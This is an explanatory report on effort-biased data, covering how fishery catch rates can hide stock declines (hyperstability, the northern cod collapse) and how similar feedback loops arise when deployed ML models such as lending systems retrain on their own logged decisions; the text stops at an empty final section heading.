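# Effort-biased data in fisheries and AI systems that shape their own training data

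## Catch rates, and the records a deployed model keeps

Effort-biased data are records concentrated where people chose to look, when that choice depended on what they expected to find. Commercial fishing is the standard example. Boats go where the fish are, so their logbooks describe those places, but scientists use the logbooks to estimate how many fish are left in the whole population. Many deployed machine-learning models produce data in a similar way. Their outputs help decide who gets a loan or which streets the police patrol, and the results of those decisions become training data for the next version. Fisheries scientists have been devising corrections for this bias since at least the 1950s, which raises the question of how much of their experience applies to machine learning.

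### What a catch rate measures

A stock is a population of fish that scientists assess, and governments manage, as one unit. It usually consists of fish of one species that share a region and mix enough to breed, though managers sometimes treat several species as one stock, according to the *Fish Stock Assessment 101 Series* (2012), a primer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A stock assessment is the scientific work used to set a catch limit. NOAA's *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025) lists three questions for an assessment: how much fishing best balances conservation against use, whether the stock is already too small to produce its maximum sustainable yield, and whether the fleet is now catching fish too fast.

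The answers depend on abundance, the number or total weight of fish in the stock. Nobody can count every fish, so assessors look for an index, a number that rises and falls with abundance but doesn't give the total. One such index is the catch rate, or catch per unit of effort (CPUE), where effort is the amount of fishing done, such as hours trawled or hooks set. The doctoral thesis *The utility of catch-per-unit-effort* (Hicks, 2013) traces its use back to 1900, when Garstang used catch rates from English trawlers to argue that fishing could exhaust the bottom fisheries.

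Logbooks and landing records are fishery-dependent data, which means they come from commercial or recreational fishing and cover the places and seasons in which people chose to fish. A fishery-independent survey uses standard gear and follows a design for where and when to sample, regardless of what the fleet is doing.

Most assessors would rather have survey data, but surveys are often expensive or impractical, while fishing produces catch and effort records anyway. Maunder and Punt (2004), in *Standardizing catch and effort data*, note that assessments of many shark and tuna stocks rely on fishery-dependent data alone. In Australia, catch rates are the only index for most fished stocks, as Haddon, Buckworth and colleagues (2018) report in *Improve catch rate standardizations to account for changes in targeting*. The records also go back further. In the main southeastern Australian fishery,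 trawl skippers have logged every haul since late 1985, while the independent survey began only in 2008 and ran every second year. In the US, NOAA lets catch rates "stand in" where survey data are missing, but the grading scheme in NOAA Fisheries' *StockSMART Data Dictionary* ranks even well-adjusted catch rates a step below a limited survey.

The reasoning that links catch rate to abundance fits in one line:

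C = q × E × N

In the equation C = q × E × N, C is the catch, E is the effort and N is the abundance. Catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Dividing both sides by effort gives the catch rate, C/E = q × N.

Suppose an hour of trawling catches one in every 100,000 fish from a stock of 10 million. The catch rate is 100 fish an hour. If the stock halves and catchability stays constant, the rate drops to 50, and the logbooks show the loss. If catchability doubles while the stock halves, the rate is still 100. The logbooks give only the product of catchability (q) and stock size (N), so neither can be worked out from them alone.

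Catch rates reliably track abundance only if catchability is constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Hicks sets out an older decomposition, q = c × a / A, where c is the efficiency of the gear, a is the area that one unit of effort sweeps, and A is the area the stock occupies. Better nets raise q, but q also rises when a shrinking stock gathers into a smaller area, even if nothing changes aboard the boats. Hoyle, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Catch per unit effort modelling for stock assessment*, add that the fish have to be within reach of the gear, which depends on factors such as water conditions and the depth at which the fish swim.

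Haddon and colleagues cite an estimate that individual boats in Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery became four to six times as effective between 1970 and 2002. If a boat had the same raw catch rate in both years, then, other things equal, the stock would have fallen to between a quarter and a sixth of its former size.

Catchability can also change when every boat stays the same. Maunder and Punt imagine two fishers and a stock of constant size. One catches fish at twice the rate of the other, and over ten years that fisher's share of the total effort falls from 80% to 20%. If the two rates are 2 and 1, the pooled catch rate falls from 1.8 to 1.2, so the index drops by a third even though the stock has not changed. Fisheries scientists try to remove such effects with statistical models, a process they call standardization, but they can only remove the effects of factors that someone recorded.

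### A lender that retrains on its own loans

A hypothetical lender trains a model on past loans to predict which applicants will repay. It lends to the applicants with the highest scores and rejects the rest. For each applicant, it logs the information they declared, their score, the decision and, if it made a loan, whether they repaid it. Logged data are records of a deployed model's inputs, its outputs and what followed. Once a year, the lender retrains the model by fitting it again with the newer records included.

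The repayment column is blank for the refused applicants, a gap that machine-learning researchers call selective labels. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that alter what they predict, calls the broader pattern a model feedback loop, in which training or validation data depend on decisions that followed from earlier predictions. Validation data are the records a developer holds back to test a model. If the lender holds back a tenth of its repayment records for that purpose, that tenth also contains only people it approved, so a good test score doesn't show that the model is accurate for anyone else.

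The lender may be refusing people who would have repaid, though perhaps this needn't concern it if its only aim is that the loans it makes get repaid. In *Causality in machine learning* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017), Google data scientists pointed out that a wrong decision not to act can stay hidden for good because it never generates the data that would contradict it. They also noted that live prediction systems are constantly revised, and that knowing where the errors are would help direct that work.

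The repayment rate in a lender's log can stay the same even when fewer applicants would repay. Suppose 10,000 people apply in the first year, of whom 6,000 would repay a loan if they got one. The lender makes 4,000 loans and 3,600 are repaid, a rate of 90%. In the second year 10,000 people apply again, but layoffs have cut the number who would repay to 5,000. The whole drop is among people the lender was refusing anyway, so 3,600 of its 4,000 loans are again repaid and the log shows the same 90% rate.

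The catch equation applies here if abundance is the number of applicants who would repay, effort is the number of loans, and catch is the number repaid. Catchability is then 0.9 / 6,000, or 0.00015, in the first year and 0.9 / 5,000, or 0.00018, in the second. This rise of a fifth exactly offset the fall in abundance, so the repayment rate stayed at 90%. If the lender had chosen its 4,000 borrowers by lottery each year, it could have expected about 2,400 repayments in the first year and about 2,000 in the second. The repayment rate would then have fallen from 60% to 50%, in proportion to the number of applicants who would repay. Catchability would have been 0.0001 in both years, because a lottery gives every applicant the same chance of receiving a loan.

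| In a fishery | For a deployed model | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | The quantity of interest in the whole population | Applicants who would repay |
| Effort | The model's choices of cases | Loans made |
| Catch | Recorded outcomes | Loans repaid |
| Catch rate | Success rate in the log | Share of loans repaid |

The comparison in the table still needs to be tested, and parts of it already fit poorly. Fishing removes fish, so effort helps cause the decline that the catch rate may conceal. Lending doesn't use up creditworthy people in any comparable way; in the example, layoffs caused the decline. The lender also has more information than a fleet, because it has application forms from everyone it refused and might notice that declared incomes were falling. A fleet has no records from water its boats never entered.

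Other systems are more like fishing boats in having no record of what they miss. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a speech recognizer whose remaining users are all native speakers. From then on, its training data comes only from native speakers, with no record of the users who left, and the model may tilt further towards native speakers.

The comparison has almost no history in print. The closest precedent is a post on a consultancy's blog, *Avoid Reinforcement Bias When Fishing in the Same Pond* (French, 2017). French imagines a boat sampling a lake for diseased fish, with a model that keeps directing it back to the spots where it found them before. The post advises reviewing some cases at random in every cycle, "say 10%", which is close to the conclusion reached below. But French uses the pond as a teaching illustration, without the catch equation or any fisheries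 research, and the returns in that pond eventually dwindle, which at least serves as a warning. A fishery where the returns hold steady is more troublesome because it lacks that warning.

Machine-learning research has studied a similar problem in policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* models a system that learns from crimes discovered by the officers it dispatched. Pagan and Elokda (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, cite its result that police return to the same neighborhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. The table and the form of the argument that follows are original to this report.

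### The argument

1. The records come from where effort went.
2. Effort depends on the quantity that the records are supposed to measure.
3. So success in the records can hold up while the whole declines.
4. The records alone cannot show that a correction for this is right.

Therefore somebody has to gather some data by a rule that ignores the model's predictions.

The first premise is close to true by definition, though "effort" may come from more than one source. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) observe that the data behind most recommender systems are selected both by the system's own actions and by users' choices about what to respond to. A company can therefore know its recommendation rule perfectly and still not know why a given record exists.

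The classic fisheries text on the second premise is Radovich's *Catch-per-unit-of-effort*, a combative symposium paper from the mid-1970s. Radovich, who worked for California's fish and game department, argued that constant catchability implies that fish are spread evenly over the grounds, that effort is spread at random, and that units of effort are independent of one another. Most fisheries meet none of these conditions. Skippers talk to each other and go where they expect good catches, and Radovich wrote that someone trying to measure abundance would struggle to design "a more biased sampling scheme".

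If boats follow fish closely enough, the distribution of fishing effort is also evidence of where fish are abundant. *Estimating Fish Abundance from the Behavior of Fishing Fleets* cites theoretical work in which the distribution of effort comes to match that of abundance as a fishery nears equilibrium. It is less clear that a model's choices are evidence about the quantity it estimates, because they follow the model's estimate, which can be badly wrong in the places nobody has checked.

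The word "can" in the third premise is right, because catch rates can mislead in either direction. They sometimes hold steady while a stock declines, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. Radovich saw this in California's sardine fishery, where crews relied more on radio, echo sounders and eventually spotter planes as the schools thinned out, so that each night's fishing took a growing share of the remaining fish. The same paper quotes John Gulland of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, who feared that steady catch rates in Peru had concealed a serious decline. Catch rates can also fall when the stock has not. Some Australian fishers told Haddon and colleagues that they now avoid tiger flathead, a plentiful species, to stay within their quotas, which would lower its catch rate even if the stock had not shrunk.

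The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Haddon and colleagues write that there is currently no way to show "solely on the basis of the data themselves" that even a standardized catch rate keeps a consistent relationship to abundance. Someone has to estimate abundance by other means and compare the two. *Offline recommender system evaluation under unobserved confounding* reports a similar result for recommender systems. When an unrecorded factor influenced both what the system did and how the user responded, existing diagnostics applied to the logs fail to reveal the resulting bias.

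However, that result depends on the unrecorded factor, and a company that runs its own model is often in a better position than a fisheries scientist because it wrote the rule that selected the cases. If the rule was partly random and the company stored the selection probabilities, it may be able to correct its log more confidently than anyone could correct a fishing logbook. Premise 4 therefore looks stronger for fisheries than for models, though how much stronger depends on the system.

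The four premises support the conclusion only if someone wants an answer about the whole population and data gathered by an independent rule would supply one at a bearable cost. Radovich recommended independent surveys but conceded that their data would be sparser and more variable than the fleet's. The National Research Council judged in *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998) that surveys usually give more consistent information than commercial or recreational catch rates, but added that this "need not always be the case", since the catchability of a survey's own gear can also drift.

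## Why catch rates can stay high while a stock falls

If catchability never changed, a graph of catch rate against abundance would be a straight line through zero. Fisheries scientists usually describe departures from that line with a power curve:

catch rate = a × abundance^b

The constant a sets only the scale of the relationship, and b sets its shape. When b is 1, the catch rate is proportional to abundance. When b is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than abundance, a pattern called hyperstability. When b is above 1, it falls faster, a pattern Hilborn and Walters called hyperdepletion in their 1992 textbook on stock assessment.

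Suppose b is 0.7 and a stock loses 90% of its fish. The catch rate falls to 0.1^0.7, or about 20%, of its old value. A manager who assumes the catch rate is proportional to the stock's size concludes that 20% of the fish remain, which is twice the true number. A quota meant to take 10% of the stock would then take 20%. If b is 1.5, the same decline cuts the catch rate by 97%, and the manager underestimates the stock at about a third of its real size.

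Under this curve, catchability equals a × abundance^(b − 1). With b at 0.7, catchability doubles as the stock falls by 90%, but the curve doesn't explain this increase. Each 1% fall in abundance also lowers the catch rate by about 0.7%, whether the stock is large or small. No value of b fits a catch rate that holds level for decades and then plunges.

### Fewer fish in less water

Suppose a stock fills 100 cells of sea, with 1,000 fish in each, and a trawl catches 10 fish per haul at that density. The stock then shrinks to 40 cells, with 1,000 fish still in each. Boats that follow the fish go on catching 10 per haul. The stock has fallen from 100,000 fish to 40,000, but the catch rate in the logbooks hasn't changed, like the lender's steady 90% repayment rate. Catchability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.00025. If the boats had fished at random across the original 100 cells, their average catch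 would have dropped from 10 fish per haul to 4.

In 1964, Paloheimo and Dickie expressed the theory behind this example as q = c × a / A, where A is the area the stock occupies. Hicks shows that the catch rate is therefore proportional to density, the number of fish per unit of area. Density tracks abundance only if the occupied area stays the same. Winters and Wheeler (1985), in *Interaction Between Stock Area, Stock Abundance, and Catchability Coefficient*, point out that many assessment models assume it does.

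Most stocks that contract probably also thin out a little, which gives values of b between 0 and 1. If a stock declines by 90% and its area halves, its density drops to a fifth of what it was. The catch rate then falls by 80%, as it does when b is 0.7. With even this moderate contraction, a manager who assumes that catch rate is proportional to abundance would overestimate the remaining stock by a factor of two.

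Contraction is harder to demonstrate in a real fishery. Gordoa and Hightower (1991), in *Changes in Catchability in a Bottom-Trawl Fishery for Cape Hake (Merluccius capensis)*, studied a stock off Angola and Namibia whose managers assumed constant catchability. They reconstructed the stock's size from the ages of the fish caught each year from 1968 to 1986, and estimated that catchability was highest when abundance was lowest. But trawl surveys from 1983 to 1989 did not show the hake's range shrinking in step with the stock. The range seemed to contract in 1986 and 1987, but this did not persist over the next two years, even though the stock was still declining. The surveys were a weak test of contraction because most of the area they covered lay south of the fishery.

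Gordoa and Hightower acknowledge that their catchability estimates also have a problem. They calculated catchability by dividing by estimated biomass. If the biomass estimate is too low in some year, catchability comes out too high, so the two tend to move in opposite directions even if they are unrelated. The water was also colder than average when catchability peaked, which may have changed where the fish were.

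### Schools, nets and search time

Herring, sardines and many other open-water fish swim in schools. When the stock declines, there may be fewer schools, or they may cover less of the sea, while each school stays just as dense. Castillo and Robotham (2004) describe this in their work on open-water fish off Chile. This pattern matters most for purse seiners, boats that draw a net around a whole school. Paloheimo and Dickie's model of such a fishery predicted that catchability would rise as abundance fell, leaving the catch rate constant.

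MacCall, who recounts that prediction in the same volume as Radovich's paper, also cites a comparison from Norway's winter herring fishery. Purse-seine catch rates there responded much less to changes in abundance than gill-net catch rates did. A gill net hangs in the water and catches the fish that swim into it, so it doesn't depend on a crew finding a school. Both gears caught herring in the same fishery, so the behavior of the fish alone can't easily explain the difference. But chasing schools with a seine can't be the only reason catch rates stay high, because MacCall also cites evidence that catchability rose as stocks shrank in three northwest Atlantic cod fisheries, including a Portuguese fleet that worked from dories, which are small open boats.

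Boats may also be able to reach only part of the stock. Clark and Mangel, in *Aggregation and Fishery Dynamics*, modeled tuna fisheries in which fish become available to the nets as they gradually join surface schools. If these schools can hold only a limited number of fish, the rest of the stock can keep refilling them while the total declines. The models could produce catch rates that were not significantly correlated with abundance and, in some cases, a sudden collapse.

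Hyperstability also comes from the way a fishery counts effort. Suppose a purse seiner takes 30 tonnes from every school it finds. While the stock is large, it needs two hours to find a school and two more to set and haul the net. If three-quarters of the schools disappear, it needs eight hours to find one. Its catch per set is still 30 tonnes. Its catch per hour at sea falls 60%, from 7.5 tonnes to 3, and its catch per hour of searching falls 75%, from 15 tonnes to 3.75. Only the last matches the decline in the stock, because catch per set leaves out search time and catch per hour at sea includes the time spent setting and hauling, which doesn't change when fish become scarce. Hicks therefore considers search time a better measure of effort for purse seiners, though hours trawled is usual for bottom trawlers. However, crews may not log the hours they spend searching.

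Gear can also fill up, because a hook that holds a fish can't catch another. A line of 1,000 hooks might be set where there are enough fish that each hook would attract three bites on average. If the bites fall at random, about 950 hooks catch a fish. When the stock halves, the average falls to 1.5 bites per hook and about 777 hooks catch a fish, only 18% fewer. When a tenth of the stock remains, about 259 do. Saturation therefore hides the early part of a decline but matters less as the stock shrinks, so a single value of b describes its effect poorly.

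### Better boats, better crews and fresh grounds

Technology raises catchability whether or not the stock is falling. If boats become 5% more effective every year, their catch rate can stay level for 14 years while the stock halves. Technology also makes amateurs more effective. *Species differences, but not habitat, influence catch rate hyperstability* (Mosley, Dassow and colleagues, 2022) cites research on South African shore-angling competitions for leerfish, in which advances in technology kept catch rates high over a long period.

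They also describe a mechanism called effort sorting. As fish become scarce, less skilled anglers catch little and give up, so the average catch rate increasingly reflects the people who can still find fish. Researchers have identified this among rainbow trout anglers in British Columbia. Effort sorting is the reverse of Maunder and Punt's example, in which the better fisher's share of the effort shrank.

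Fleets can also keep their catch rates up by depleting one ground and then moving to the next, which fisheries scientists call serial depletion. Suppose divers have ten equally rich reefs and each year fish a new one down to a fifth of its original stock. Ignoring regrowth, the average catch rate is the same in all ten years, while the total stock falls by 80%. In the eleventh year, the divers have to return to a reef with only a fifth of its original stock. Neubauer (2017), in *Spatial bias in pāua Haliotis iris catch-per-unit-effort*, notes that researchers have linked numerous collapses of abalone and other slow-moving or fixed shellfish to serial depletion.

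These mechanisms can all produce the same flat trend in yearly catch rates, but they should look different in more detailed data.

| Mechanism | What more detailed data would show |
|---|---|
| Range contraction | Boats bunch together; hauls on the abandoned grounds find few fish, while density elsewhere is normal |
| Schooling or spawning aggregations | Catch per set, or catch in the spawning season, holds up while the number of schools or the off-season catch rate falls |
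| Uncounted search time | Catch per haul stays level while boats make fewer hauls per day at sea |
| Gear saturation | Hooks or traps come up nearly full at first; later the catch rate becomes sensitive to abundance |
| Better technology | Newly equipped boats outfish older ones on the same ground at the same time |
| Effort sorting | Individual catch rates fall and people leave, but the average holds |
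| Serial depletion | The catch rate falls on each ground while the pooled rate holds and the fleet moves on |

Many of these signs would appear in logbooks if skippers recorded their positions, equipment and search time. Range contraction is harder to confirm, because boats can also bunch together when fuel becomes expensive or a government closes other areas. Someone has to sample the abandoned grounds to find out whether the fish have left.

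A recovery would help separate some of the explanations. If a stock spreads out again as it grows, catchability should fall, whereas the effect of better sonar should remain. Estimated catchability for Cape hake fell after 1981, when large numbers of young fish joined the stock. That fits a link with abundance better than it fits steadily improving equipment, although the doubts about how Gordoa and Hightower calculated catchability still apply.

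### How common hyperstability is

The broadest evidence comes from Harley, Myers and Dunn's *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (2001). They compiled 297 series of catch rates, paired each with abundance estimates from research trawl surveys, and fitted the power curve. They then looked more closely at cod, flatfish and gadiformes (the order that includes cod), and found mean values of b from 0.64 to 0.75. With b in that range, if 90% of a stock disappeared, the catch rate would fall by only 77% to 82%, so managers would think they had roughly twice as many fish as they did.

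These are averages over many fisheries, and they don't give a correction that would work for any one of them. For cod, the least hyperstable group, 76% of the estimated distribution of b lay below 1, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that a given cod fishery isn't hyperstable. The catch rates were also noisy. Even for flatfish, which had the most precise indices, the typical error was about 42% of the value, so a change from one year to the next may mean very little.

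The surveys used for comparison also contain errors. Random error in a measure of abundance tends to flatten the fitted curve, which makes fisheries look more hyperstable than they are. Harley and colleagues used models that allow for observation error, but these overestimated b by about 10% in tests on simulated data. Correcting for that would lower their range to roughly 0.58 to 0.68. A systematic error in the surveys would be harder to detect. If survey catches also fall more slowly than the stock, comparing the fleet with the survey makes the fleet's catch rate look closer to proportional to abundance than it is.

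*The illusion of plenty* (Erisman, Allen and colleagues, 2011) examines catch rates and abundance in two sport fisheries in southern California, one for kelp bass and one for barred sand bass. Both species gather to spawn in summer, and California has banned commercial fishing for them since 1953. About 80% of the annual catch came in the spawning months, although most fishing trips also took place in summer. The study measured catch rates as the number of fish caught per angler trip on passenger boats. It measured abundance by the weight of fish that three power stations drew in with their cooling water, recorded in 1,086 surveys between 1980 and 2008, and by divers' counts of adult kelp bass at two reefs.

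By the power-station measure, both species had declined by at least 90% since 1980. The divers' counts of kelp bass fell by 79%. Comparing the kelp bass catch rate with all the abundance data together gave a b of 0.46, which means a 90% loss of fish cuts the catch rate by about 65%. The barred sand bass catch rate had no correlation with abundance. It stayed roughly level from 1963 to 2003 and then fell steeply. Between 2000 and 2008 it dropped by 70%, and the total catch by 97%. Assessments in the early 1990s had judged both fisheries sustainable.

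Erisman and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two species spawn. Barred sand bass gather in groups of tens or hundreds of thousands at six main sites, at the same time each year, so anglers could keep finding plenty of fish until fish became sparse at those few sites. Kelp bass form much smaller groups on most of the region's reefs. Anglers depleted those reefs one after another and the catch rate declined over decades, so anyone who looked at the kelp bass records could have seen that the stock was in trouble, but not how badly.

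The kelp bass result is also better supported than the barred sand bass result. The power stations mostly caught fish about 19 centimeters long, smaller than the size at which either species matures, while anglers could keep only fish at least 12 inches (about 30 centimeters) long. For kelp bass, divers' counts of adults agreed fairly well with the power-station figures. Barred sand bass had no such check, so the lack of correlation may be partly due to the measure of abundance. Erisman and colleagues think a warmer ocean contributed to both declines, but this doesn't affect the comparison, since a reliable index should fall whatever the cause of the decline.

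Mosley and colleagues studied six species of freshwater fish in 210 lakes. They compared catch rates from interviews with Wisconsin anglers to results from official electrofishing surveys, in which crews stun fish with an electric current and count them. Across 872 pairs of catch rates and survey results, they found that b differed a great deal between species. They had expected little difference because Harley and colleagues had earlier found similar values across ten marine species.

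| Species | Estimated b | Catch rate with a tenth of the fish, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Walleye | 0.76 | 17% |
| Largemouth bass | 0.44 | 36% |
| Smallmouth bass | 0.28 | 53% |
| Bluegill | 0.25 | 56% |
| Black crappie | 0.22 | 61% |
| Yellow perch | 0.06 | 86% |

The last column applies the power curve to each estimate. Most lakes contributed only one or two years of data for a species, so the curves mainly compare lakes that have many fish with lakes that have few. Catch rates in a single lake may follow a different curve as its stock declines.

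Nobody knows why the species differ so much. Yellow perch and walleye belong to the same family and prefer similar water temperatures, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Mosley and colleagues had expected habitat to matter, since fish with few places to hide or feed should crowd together, but they found an effect in only 2 of 36 tests. The data might not have revealed a weak effect.

The electrofishing survey in their study was itself hyperstable for walleye. They compared its catches with population estimates made by marking fish, releasing them and counting how many were caught again. This gave the survey a b of 0.66 or 0.78, depending on whether they measured density by lake area or by shoreline length. The anglers' b of 0.76 was measured against the survey, and the exponents of two chained power curves multiply, so their b against true walleye density would be around 0.5 to 0.6.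 The same check on largemouth bass gave a b of 1, though from only 13 lakes. They did not check the survey for the other four species.

### Catch rates that fall too fast, and ones that track the stock

Boats that seek out the densest fish can also produce hyperdepletion. If a few rich patches hold part of a stock and the rest is scattered thinly over poorer ground, the fleet fishes down the rich patches first, and its catch rate falls quickly while many fish remain elsewhere. The outcome depends on whether the fish regroup. Schools that re-form on the fishing grounds keep the catch rate up, whereas abalone stay more or less where they are and so don't refill the patches that have been fished down.

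Neubauer simulated an abalone fishery on a coastline of 50 areas, in which divers chose where to go based on how much they expected to catch. He ran the model 240 times, each for 20 years, with a quota cut halfway through. In most runs the catch rate exaggerated the stock's decline, a bias called hyperdepletion. The bias was larger when some areas were much more productive than others. It grew again just after the quota cut, which could lead managers to think the cut had failed. But these results depended on the biology he assumed. With a different model of population growth, there was less hyperdepletion, and by the end the catch rate overestimated the recovery in most runs. Catch rates that exaggerate declines are also an issue in a long dispute over Pacific tuna.

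Studies disagree about how catch rates track the abundance of orange roughy, a long-lived deep-sea fish that forms dense aggregations. Erisman and colleagues list it among the few aggregating species for which researchers had demonstrated hyperstability. Hicks later analyzed four Australian and New Zealand stocks, using records from the beginning of each fishery, and found that hyperdepletion was more likely. He estimated an 83% probability of hyperdepletion for an orange roughy stock outside his sample. Knowing that a species aggregates is evidently not enough to predict whether catch rates will understate or overstate its decline.

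In Hicks's simulations of a managed fishery, hyperstable catch rates were especially dangerous because they led managers to let the stock fall too low, while hyperdepletion mainly meant that the fleet caught somewhat less in the early years. Assessors can estimate b along with the stock size instead of fixing b at 1. When Hicks tested this on simulated data, the estimates were about right on average but varied widely from one run to the next.

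Some catch rates do follow abundance reasonably well. This can happen when fish spread out again quickly after each haul, because it then matters less where the boats go. Detailed location records also help. Neubauer cites an experiment in which divers carrying GPS loggers deliberately fished down small areas of abalone. Their catch rate was a fairly reliable measure of the remaining biomass at that scale, although the relationship was still somewhat curved. By some estimates, the catch rates of walleye anglers in Wisconsin are fairly close to proportional to abundance. Mosley and colleagues cite an earlier study that put b at 0.83 for these anglers, though another put it at 0.53.

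For Cape hake, catchability was steady or rose only gradually from 1968 to 1978, so the catch rate would have been a usable guide to the stock's size in those years. Catchability then fluctuated widely between 1979 and 1983, a period that included the lowest estimated abundance and the highest estimated catchability.

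## The collapse of northern cod and the argument over its cause

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, and they once supported the largest cod fishery in the world. The stock collapsed around 1990 while trawlers were still reporting good catch rates, and fisheries scientists often cite it as a warning against relying on such data. Almost everyone agrees that the catch rates were misleading in the last few years before the collapse, but there is disagreement about how much this contributed to it.

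For a century before 1950, the annual catch of northern cod averaged about 250,000 tonnes, according to Harris (1990) in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*. Foreign trawlers then helped push it to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. It cut the total catch and aimed to take about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Quotas rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984 as the stock recovered, according to Emery (1992) in *The Northern Cod Crisis*.

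### How the assessments used catch rates

The assessors estimated the size of the stock by working backwards from the catch. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, give the usual formula:

N = C × e^(m/2) + S × e^m

N is the number of fish of one age at the start of a year, C is the number that boats caught, and S is the number still alive a year later. The natural mortality rate, m, covers deaths from everything except fishing. Assessors normally set it at 0.2, which means about 18% of the fish would die each year if nobody fished.

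Suppose boats caught 30 million fish of one age and 50 million survived. The formula gives 94 million at the start of the year. An assessor who believes 100 million survived gets 155 million, which is 65% too high. If the catch was the same a year earlier, the error in that year's estimate is 50%. Estimates for years further back become fairly reliable if the catch records and m are right. The estimate for the current year, which the quota depends on, is only as accurate as the index used to estimate the number of survivors.

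Northern cod had two such indices, the catch rates of offshore trawlers and a research-vessel survey that began in 1978. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, trace how the roles of the two indices changed.

| Assessment | Index used to estimate the current stock |
|---|---|
| 1978–79 | Fishing effort of the offshore fleets |
| 1980–83 | Trawler catch rates, though assessors also tried the survey in 1982 |
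| 1984 | Catch rates and survey separately, then an average |
| 1985 | Catch rates from 1977 onwards |
| 1986–87 | Catch rates and survey separately, then a value based on both |
| 1988 | Both in one calculation, with about seven times as much weight on the survey |
| 1989 | Catch rates and survey separately, then an average |
| 1990 to January 1992 | Both in one calculation |
| May and June 1992 | Survey only |

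The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who worked on the assessments, recall in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that the survey always gave a less optimistic estimate. They write that assessors usually chose a figure midway between the two because there were no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

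The 1986 survey recorded far more cod than the surveys before it. A stock can't grow that quickly, but the assessors had reason to suspect that the earlier surveys had missed fish of all kinds. The water near the seabed had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, and the surveys in those years had also found fewer flatfish of kinds that hardly anyone was fishing for. The 1987 assessment accepted the high figure and put the stock of cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Three years later, the assessors thought the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of the size they had estimated in 1987.

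By early 1989 the scientists had concluded that the existing strategy allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, which Emery says would "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its present size. It also appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, which concluded that fishing had been killing cod at twice the intended rate or more since 1977. The panel said the scientists had been "lulled by false data signals". The government lowered the quota slowly, to about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. Between the 1991 and 1992 assessments, the estimate of harvestable cod dropped by 500,000 tonnes. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which had supported some 31,000 jobs.

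### Hyperaggregation

Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of Fish and Fisheries*, worked out what the trawlers' catch rates had been measuring by comparing observers' records of 275,488 hauls aboard Canadian trawlers with acoustic and trawl surveys. The hauls ran from 1981 to 1992, according to *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000), which describes the same set. Observers covered about a fifth of fishing days before 1987, and at least 90% of the winter fishery after that. Because the data came from observers, dishonest logbooks can't easily explain the pattern.

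The clearest results come from the Bonavista corridor, a migration route across the continental shelf in the southern part of the stock's range. Survey crews using echo sounders there in late spring and early summer found over 450,000 tonnes of cod in 1990, about 125,000 tonnes in 1992 and less than 25,000 tonnes in 1993. Between 1990 and 1992, the area with dense concentrations of fish shrank from 1,250 square kilometers to about 100, and the area the trawlers fished shrank with it. Catch rates followed the local density of the fish and did not reflect the decline of the stock. Rose and Kulka used the term hyperaggregation for this pattern, in which the remaining fish gathered more densely as their numbers fell and the fleet concentrated in the same places.

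In those two years the corridor lost about 72% of its cod, while the area of dense fish shrank by 92%. If all the cod had been inside the dense patches, the density there would have risen from 360 tonnes per square kilometer to 1,250. Some fish were outside the patches, so the true change was different, but this kind of crowding can raise the catch rate even as a stock collapses. The range contraction in the previous section could only keep the catch rate level, because density stayed constant.

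The corridor held an unusual amount of cod in 1990. Rose and colleagues report densities in the south four times those of the 1980s, while cod were disappearing from the north. They found that every index they had for the south, including the acoustic and trawl surveys, rose as the whole stock declined, so a research survey of the corridor alone would have been as misleading as the trawlers' data.

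Rose and colleagues think that cold water, changes in the food supply and the effects of long-term fishing on cod behavior drove the cod south. Hutchings and Myers, in *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (1994), had argued for serial depletion, in which the fish stayed where they were and trawlers fished out one local group after another, starting in the north. Rose and colleagues point out that the distribution also changed in places where nobody was fishing, and that cod caught in the south in the early 1990s had northern traits. They had more vertebrae than is usual for southern cod, made more of the antifreeze that protects cod in icy water, and were small for their age. Serial depletion also doesn't easily explain why catch rates rose in the south. Still, Lilly, Shelton and colleagues (1999), in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, treated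 the question as open and cited analyses on both sides.

Inshore crews used traps and gillnets, which cannot follow the fish as well as a trawler can. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries*, found that inshore fishermen reported catch-rate declines of 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Harris thought the fishermen's skepticism about official estimates might have served as a warning.

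That contrast with the trawlers is suggestive, though the inshore evidence is weak. Murphy and Shelton reanalyzed catch records from 1985 to 1991 and confirmed that gillnet catch rates fell in the southernmost of the stock's three management divisions. For traps, the trend depended on how the catch rates were averaged. If one boat catches 100 kilograms in an hour and another catches 100 kilograms in ten hours, the average of their two catch rates is 55 kilograms an hour, but their total catch divided by their total time is about 18. The trap catch rate in that division fell by the first method and held fairly steady from 1988 by the second. The records also left out effort by boats under 35 feet long, which landed most of the inshore cod.

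### Whether catch rates led the assessments astray

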